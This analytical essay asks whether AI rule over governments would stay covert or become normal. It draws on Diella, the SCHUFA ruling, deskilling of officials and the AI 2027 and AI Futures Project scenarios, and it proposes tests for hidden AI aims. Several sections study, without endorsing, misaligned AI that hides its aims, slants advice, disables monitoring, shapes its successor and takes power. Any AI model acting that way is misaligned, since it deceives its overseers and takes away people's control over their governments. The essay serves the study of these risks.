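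So far, Diella mainly shows that giving an AI an official title can draw attention away from the people responsible. To learn why a company won a contract, people still have to ask who wrote the criteria, who runs the software and who signed the contract.

A less famous Albanian plan comes closer to a shadow apparatus. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault describes 83 AI assistants, each serving one member of parliament, that would brief members on missed sessions and suggest responses during debates. The government expected them to be working by the end of 2026. Eighty-three members are a majority of Albania's 140-seat parliament, enough to pass a law, and one family of AI systems could be advising all of them. The members would still hear from party leaders, voters and colleagues, and suggesting what a member says in a debate is much less influence than deciding how that member votes.

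**Anthropic**, the American company that makes the Claude models, estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February. Of the four cases, this is the strongest evidence of delegation, because AI systems are leading skilled work and their share of it grew very quickly. But the leader of a project may have no say over its purpose or budget, so the figure does not show that Claude decides what Anthropic does. The estimate also relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the company's knowledge of how much it has delegated comes partly from the systems doing the work.

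### Looking past the signature

If a person signs whatever a computer recommends, a court may have to decide who made the decision. The European Union's Court of Justice dealt with a version of this problem in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts.

A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA for details of the data and the calculation. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline, claiming trade secrecy, and said it merely supplied information to the businesses that made the decisions.

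EU data protection law gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA had argued that the right did not apply to the score because it had only produced a number and the bank had refused the loan. But the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. The judges also saw that SCHUFA's interpretation would leave applicants without protection, since the bank could not explain a calculation it had not made and SCHUFA would not have to.

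The court therefore considered what the score did in practice as well as who formally refused the loan. A similar approach could help expose a decision handoff elsewhere, but the ruling has a limited reach. It concerns decisions about individuals that use their personal data, so it would not cover an AI-drafted regulation on railway brakes. The law also allows some automated decisions, such as those made with a person's explicit consent. And a court needs evidence of how officials use a recommendation before it can find that they draw strongly on it, which is why the American dispute over records matters.

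### Keeping the office and losing the skill

Human officials could keep all their legal powers and still lose the ability to use them. Suppose a transport ministry lets AI systems write its safety rules for fifteen years while its staff review the drafts. A new minister then wants the staff to write the rules themselves. The law allows this and every post is filled, but few of the staff have ever written a safety rule from scratch.

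Reviewing a proposal takes judgement, but it does not give people practice in finding the options, choosing between them under pressure and carrying out the choice. People usually learn to judge difficult work by having done something like it. A ministry would also have the most reason to give AI its slowest and most expensive work, which is often the work that trains its best staff. The older officials could keep reviewing competently for years, so the loss of skill might not show until they retired.

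Good AI systems could make this worse, because officials would stay in practice if they had to rewrite poor drafts. If the drafts were excellent, nothing would go wrong to reveal what the staff could no longer do, and paying people to do the same work by hand would look wasteful.

The Soviet experience gives the argument some support. When party committees withdrew after 1988, the local soviets had the legal authority to replace them but too few trained people. The US Department of Transportation lost a net of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees in about a year, including more than 100 lawyers, while its leaders planned to have Gemini write rules. ProPublica attributes the departures to the administration's workforce cuts, not to AI, but they leave fewer people who can check Gemini's drafts or write rules without it.

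Some losses of skill are harmless. Hardly any ministry could still calculate its payroll by hand, for example. The skills worth protecting are those an official needs to recognise a bad proposal and produce a better one. Airlines similarly make pilots practise in simulators for emergencies they will probably never face. A ministry could write a few rules each year without AI and compare them with the system's versions. It would have to fund this even in years when the system's versions were better, which is when a finance ministry would be most likely to cut the funding.

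## Would AI rule stay covert or become normal?

Officials who stop practising their work could lose control of a ministry without anyone trying to take it. AI rule could then become normal, as people watched AI systems decide more and more, got used to it and eventually wrote it into the rules. Some AI researchers worry more about a system that takes control deliberately and conceals it. AI rule would then stay covert, and people would believe that their officials were deciding until it was too late to do anything about it.

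### The argument that AI would hide its rule

This argument concerns a misaligned AI system, meaning one whose aims differ from those its developers intended. It runs as follows:

1. If a misaligned system showed that it meant to rule, humans would stop it while they still could.
2. A capable system would foresee this.
3. It could keep its influence hidden.
4. It would therefore hide until humans could no longer remove it.

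In the "race" ending of the scenario *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, a fictional American company has an AI system, Agent-4, that does most of its research but secretly works against the company. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's aims instead of the company's. By December 2027 Agent-5 is on its way to becoming a trusted adviser to most senior US officials. It could plausibly attempt an open coup, but humans could probably still switch it off, so it works through existing institutions. It slants its advice, trades favours between politicians and breaks rules only when it is extremely sure that nobody will notice. By mid-2028 it still needs officials' permission for major decisions, and they almost always give it.

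The story gives a reason to doubt that humans would stop such a system. Researchers at the company find signs that Agent-4 is deceiving them, and a whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas and foreign leaders demand a pause. The committee overseeing the company then votes six to four to keep using Agent-4, because a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. If people will keep using a misaligned system after a public warning, it has less reason to hide.

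But the committee had only circumstantial evidence, and two changed votes would have stopped Agent-4. If Agent-4 had plainly said it intended to take over, at least two members would presumably have changed their votes. So a weaker form of the premise holds. People may ignore hints when stopping would require a large sacrifice, but they would probably not ignore a declaration. A misaligned system would need to hide its aims, but it could survive a fair amount of suspicion.

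The system would also need a reason to wait. One built to finish a task by Friday gains nothing from power it might hold in ten years. Even a system with long-term aims might do better by working honestly than by attempting a takeover that could fail. A fairly weak system might misjudge its chances and reveal itself too early, alerting people to the threat.

The usual reply is that developers want systems that can carry out long projects, which requires planning for distant results. Testing could also leave in use the systems that are best at hiding their aims. Suppose that ten systems out of 100 have harmful aims, and that developers find and withdraw eight of them. The share of harmful systems falls from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent, but the two that remain are good at hiding. Passing a test is therefore imperfect evidence of safety, although this does not show that harmful systems are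 common to begin with.

Hiding influence over a government seems harder than hiding an aim. Computers log what AI systems do, other AI systems can monitor them, and officials can ask a competing company's system for a second opinion. Communist parties could not have hidden their rule from the officials who carried it out, because those officials had to know whose orders to follow.

An AI adviser would not have that problem, because an official who accepts a sensible-looking recommendation does not have to know that it also serves another purpose. Concealment might be easiest inside the AI companies. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) points out that the most advanced systems will first be used by the companies that develop them, where outsiders see very little. According to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, researchers can already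 produce AI models that conceal a loyalty from some kinds of audit. Steering a government for years while experts look for signs of it would be far more difficult, so covert AI rule is plausible for future systems but unproven.

Waiting is also risky, because developers replace their AI systems often and a system that plans to act in five years may be retired after one. Agent-4 avoids this by designing its own successor. A misaligned system that can't influence its replacement might do better to act early, or to reveal itself and bargain. The argument for patient concealment is therefore much stronger if AI systems do most AI research.

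### When a person is behind the AI

Two other bodies of work often come up in support of the covert argument, but they are mainly about human plotters.

*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* is a story by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In it, the head of the leading AI company fears that the government will push him aside. In August 2027 he secretly has the company's AI systems made loyal to him. A government committee takes formal control of the company soon afterwards, but the systems already serve him. By the end of 2028 a politician with close ties to him has won the presidency and made him a special adviser. He then replaces the president's other advisers with his own people.

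The story assumes that developers can give AI systems the aims they want, but that nobody can check what those aims are. The AI Futures Project acknowledges some tension between these two assumptions. The story also assumes that one company is well ahead of the rest and that its head wants power badly enough to try to take it. Team members put the chance of a company head becoming dictator with AI's help at between 2 and 20 per cent, supposing that AI systems do not take over themselves. These are probably rough guesses, since they vary tenfold within one small team.

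If the company head makes the decisions, he is the ruler and the AI is his instrument. However, the AI Futures Project notes that an AI loyal to him and an AI exploiting him would look basically identical from outside. He might not know which kind he has either. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how plotters could succeed with systems that only appeared loyal, and then lose power to them.

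Secret loyalties still differ from accidental misalignment in several ways, according to *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*. The threat of prison may deter a human plotter, but not a training process. A plotter has to interfere with the company's systems, which may leave evidence, and auditors can work through a fairly short list of people who might benefit. But a secretly loyal AI has a powerful human ally with money and legal authority, while a misaligned AI may have no allies.

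*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* adds that a plotter is unlikely to get into every leading AI company, so systems from different companies could check one another. That safeguard might not work against misalignment, because companies that use similar training methods could produce systems with similar faults.

These differences make human plots weak evidence for what a misaligned AI would do. People have plotted coups for thousands of years, and they have an obvious reason to hide their plots because they could go to prison. The claim that an AI system would have comparable ambitions needs its own support.

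Human plotters don't always have to hide either. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president announces that AI systems throughout the executive branch will put presidential instructions first, with only minimal legal checks. The press objects and officials resign, but the courts allow it, and enough people accept the arrangement that the president doesn't need the systems to be secretly loyal.

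### The argument that it would become normal

The rival argument needs neither a plotter nor a misaligned system. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small changes, even if no AI system ever made a bid for power. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe a similar loss of control, which comes about through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions". Applied to government, the argument has four steps:

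1. Competition rewards those who defer to better advice.
2. Humans go on signing decisions, for legal and political reasons.
3. Approval becomes a habit.
4. The rules eventually record the habit.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect managers who refuse to rely on AI to lose to managers who rely on it. This competitive pressure is weaker in much of government, since a transport ministry does not go bankrupt if another country writes railway rules faster. It is strongest in the armed forces, where a slow decision could lose a battle.

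The most serious objection is that people with power usually try to keep it. A shareholder who lets AI run a company still wants the profits, and a president who lets AI draft policy still wants to choose its direction. If their AI systems reliably serve them, they can delegate nearly all the work and compete as hard as anyone else while keeping the final say. Most people might then lose influence to other people rather than to AI.

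The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that keeping the final say is itself a handicap, because owners who let their AI systems act freely would outcompete owners who insisted on supervising them. Whether he is right depends largely on whether human control reduces output once or repeatedly. Suppose two countries start level and one of them keeps humans in control. If this reduces its output by 10 per cent once, it stays at 90 per cent of its rival's size, which it can probably tolerate. If it falls behind by another 2 per cent every year, it will be about half its rival's size after 35 years. Checking each new generation of AI systems would reduce output repeatedly, but the loss could shrink as the methods improve. Nobody has good figures for it yet.

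A leader's wish for power can also speed up the process. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI systems, if successfully controlled, do not build independent power bases, take bribes or challenge orders on grounds of conscience. A president who distrusts the civil service may be glad to replace it with AI. This would strengthen the president at first, but it would also remove the people who could have warned that the AI's advice was bad.

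Human officials might stay in place under AI rule because the law requires ministers to sign orders and voters want someone to blame. Kulveit and colleagues imagine that elections and parliaments continue and politicians officially make the decisions, but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is.

A signature is still a legal power, however, and in 1989 Soviet deputies began using their legal powers after decades of disuse. But those deputies knew enough to question a ministerial nominee. Mowshowitz doubts that human oversight would help much if the overseers did not understand the decisions and expected to lose their jobs for slowing things down. This doubt is persuasive for technical matters such as financial regulation, but much less so for a decision to go to war, which politicians and voters would argue about regardless of what an AI system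 recommended.

Each AI recommendation that officials accept makes the next one easier to accept, especially if the results are good. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the resulting dependence to a country's dependence on its power grid, which it cannot switch off without enormous harm. A conspicuous failure could break the habit. If an AI-written safety rule caused a fatal train crash, ministers would probably order people to draft the rules again, at least for a while. But they could only do this if they still had people able to write the rules, and they might buy a better AI system instead.

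An agency's rules might first allow officials to use AI advice, then expect them to use it, and finally require them to justify ignoring it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that governments could eventually remove humans from certain decisions, on the grounds that they cause errors and delay. But legislators could also change the rules in the other direction and protect human decisions, just as China dropped the article on the party's leadership from its constitution in 1982 and restored it only in 2018.

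Kulveit and colleagues also explain why citizens might struggle to reverse the process. States have needed ordinary people to pay taxes, serve in armies and staff offices, which has given rulers a reason to listen to them. If AI systems supplied the revenue, security forces and administration, that reason would weaken. They cite "rentier states", which rely on income from oil or similar sources and tend to be less responsive to citizens. The comparison is suggestive, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may survive a change in the state's source of revenue.

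### Are voters and governments resisting?

AI rule may not become normal through habit if people are already pushing back against AI, as American voters did in the midterm elections of November 2026. Opponents of AI data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (PBS News, 2026) reported that the Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from the Republicans had all campaigned on hard lines against data centres. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) described how campaign groups that favoured faster AI development spent heavily but won little.

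Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of 15 defeated House Republicans had records of supporting AI. But it was a bad year for Republicans in general, and the figure means little without knowing how many of the Republicans who kept their seats had similar records. Mills also quotes a Republican pollster who found that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1 per cent, but that voters wanted the Democrats to crack down on AI companies, as well as health insurers and drug companies. Voters seem to dislike the AI industry without yet choosing candidates because of it.

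Data centres are also unusually easy to oppose, because people can see them, may blame them for their electricity bills, and can vote to keep them out of their town. The public doesn't vote on whether officials read drafts before approving them. The midterms therefore show that Americans can resist AI when it affects them visibly, but they are weak evidence of whether Americans would notice or mind a gradual change inside government offices.

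Governments have also promised human control. The phrase "always under human control" comes from China's account of the September 2026 talks between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump, as Stan (2026) reported in *‘Always under human control’*. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side has explained how this will work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The two leaders also disagree about wider rules, judging by Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

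A promise to keep humans involved could prevent fully automatic attacks, which would be valuable, but it would do less to stop humans from handing decisions to AI. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a target, and no information except what the AI system provides, still counts as involved. According to the argument for normalisation, humans will stay involved in this sense. A stronger agreement would give the officer enough time, a separate source of information and protection from punishment for refusing.

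### Would it count as rule?

Mowshowitz stresses that gradual disempowerment does not require AI systems to disobey, revolt or collude. He was answering the economist Tyler Cowen, who, by Mowshowitz's account, assumed that people would control AI systems because they owned them, and that any danger had to come from AI systems acting together. If no AI system wants power, "AI rule" may seem an odd name for the result of gradual disempowerment.

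Cowen's assumption about ownership has some merit. An official with a trustworthy AI adviser could ask whether she was losing control of her department, and the adviser would tell her the truth and help her regain control if she wanted to. A misaligned adviser would have a reason to reassure her. So a good solution to misalignment would remove much of the danger in any one office.

Even after an honest warning, though, she might still feel pressure to carry on so that her country does not fall behind. This is why Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each AI system faithful to its user is not enough.

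In Aghion and Tirole's model, losing real authority does little harm to a boss whose subordinate wants the same things. Losing it to an AI system that shared her aims would likewise do little harm to a minister. But the system would have real authority whether or not it shared her aims, and she might not be able to tell if it did.

### Two mixed answers

An AI system might conceal its rule at first and admit it later. The German communists did this after 1945, and so does a company head in the AI Futures Project's story. Once secure, he becomes a "shogun-like figure" behind a powerless president, like the generals who ruled Japan in the emperor's name. Foreign diplomats settle matters with him before the presidents hold a ceremonial meeting. The public learns of his position in stages. He rescues the president from a mishandled crisis, Congress reverses a disastrous law at his urging, and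 his dominance "becomes a joke, then a meme, then a fait accompli".

A human ruler has good reasons to rule openly eventually. He may want the credit, and foreign governments and officials need to know whom to deal with. It is less clear that an AI system would gain anything from ruling openly, because if officials already follow its recommendations, announcing that it rules would only give them a reason to stop.

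Alternatively, an AI system could rule openly while hiding its goals. This fits the later part of *AI 2027* better than "covert" rule does. The scenario's summary describes humans who "voluntarily give autonomy to seemingly aligned AIs". In the story, the public knows that AI systems run much of the economy and advise the government. By 2029 leaders lead in name only, and everyone understands that the AI systems could overpower humanity. People are calm about this because they mistakenly believe the systems are on their side, and in 2030 the AI wipes out humanity.

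A power can rule openly and still hide an aim, as the Soviet Union did when it made a secret agreement with Nazi Germany. Whether AI rule would be covert or normal is therefore a separate question for the fact that AI rules, how it rules and what it aims to do.

| Case | The fact of rule | The method | The aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending, 2028–29 | Mostly visible, though many people still regard it as advice | Hidden: slanted advice and disabled monitoring | Hidden |
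| The company head, before he is secure | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| The company head, afterwards | Becomes public by stages | Mostly hidden | Partly open |
| A president with openly loyal AI systems | Open | Open in outline | Loyalty open, further plans perhaps hidden |
| Gradual disempowerment | Visible office by office, though nobody may add it up | Public in principle, too complex for most people to follow | Possibly no single aim |

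The argument that AI systems would hide applies mainly to their aims. Humans would have the strongest reason to shut down a system if they learned that it was working against them. They have much less reason to shut one down merely because officials take its advice, since they may be pleased with the results. The argument for normalisation is that people would come to accept AI rule openly, whatever the systems' aims.

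Both arguments can therefore be right. A misaligned system would not have to gain influence in secret if ministries were already handing over decisions in public. It could do good work, accept the responsibilities people offered it and hide only its aim. This seems easier than fully covert rule, because the system would have far less to hide. It still requires a misaligned system, and the main disagreement is over how likely that is.

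### How much the communist record can tell us

Communist parties mostly ruled in the open, but for several reasons this is only limited evidence that AI systems would too.

The Bolsheviks claimed the right to lead before they had any power, and they justified that claim with a doctrine. Companies, by contrast, sell AI systems as assistants, and customers would probably cancel their contracts if a system claimed a historical right to govern. The claim that AI makes better decisions could one day serve as a kind of doctrine, but people who accept that an adviser is clever do not usually conclude that it has a right to rule.

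A party also consists of people, who can reveal what it did. Much of what historians know about Ulbricht's instructions in Berlin comes from Wolfgang Leonhard, who broke with the party and wrote a book. An AI system is unlikely to publish such an account, but investigators may have its logs, and they can put the same question to a copy of it many times, which historians could not do with Ulbricht.

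The communist parties that ruled most openly already controlled the army and the police, so admitting their power was fairly safe. Today's AI systems run on computers that humans own and can switch off, so the closer comparison is with rulers who felt insecure. In the clearest communist examples, East Germany and Cambodia, such rulers hid their power. This gives some support to the argument that AI rule would stay covert, but only for a system that has something to hide and knows it is vulnerable.

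The known cases are also few, and historians are less likely to know about the secret ones. Suppose ten regimes ruled openly and ten in secret. If historians identified all the open ones but only two of the secret ones, they would conclude that covert rule was rare. Still, ruling a large country in secret for decades would probably leave some trace. When the Soviet archives opened, they revealed much about how the Politburo worked, but no hidden group that had been giving it orders. Brief or partial covert rule, such as control of one ministry, could easily disappear from the record.

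The record is also a poor guide to whether voters in a democracy would get used to AI systems making their government's decisions. Soviet citizens got used to party rule partly because they could not vote against it and the police punished those who objected.

### What evidence would help to decide

Officials would approve more and more AI recommendations on either account, so that trend is not much use as evidence. Good behaviour is ambiguous too, since a system waiting for its chance would also behave well. In *AI 2027*, people's trust grows with every week that passes without a betrayal. But if a system with hidden aims would give itself away in one week out of a thousand, a full year without an incident should lower the odds that it has such aims by only about 5 per cent.

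It would be more useful to look for things that one account predicts and the other does not.

| What to examine | Would favour hidden aims | Would favour open normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on the AI system's own monitoring, access or replacement | Worse or more slanted than its advice on comparable subjects | As good as its advice on other subjects |
| Behaviour when the system appears to be unobserved | Changes in ways that increase its influence | Stays the same |
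| Recommendations from different companies' systems | One system repeatedly favours the same outside interest | Differences have ordinary explanations, such as different data |
| Where officials rely on AI most | Wherever the system gains influence, even if it saves little work | Wherever it saves the most time or money |
| Written rules | Still describe humans as deciding, while the system works to avoid scrutiny | Openly expect officials to follow AI advice or justify rejecting it |

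None of these tests would be conclusive. An AI system might give poor advice about its own monitoring because the subject is difficult, and several systems with the same hidden fault might agree. A very capable system might also recognise that it was being tested. But if slanted advice kept appearing under different conditions, always in favour of the system's own influence, it would be hard to explain as habit or convenience.

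A government could also test the public's reaction by publishing, for one department, how often officials changed an AI system's recommendations and how long they spent on each decision. If an outcry led the department to go back to making its own decisions, anyone who benefited from the old arrangement would have had a reason to hide it. If people did not mind learning that officials had accepted 98 out of 100 recommendations, there would be little need to hide the fact of AI rule, and investigators could concentrate on its aims.
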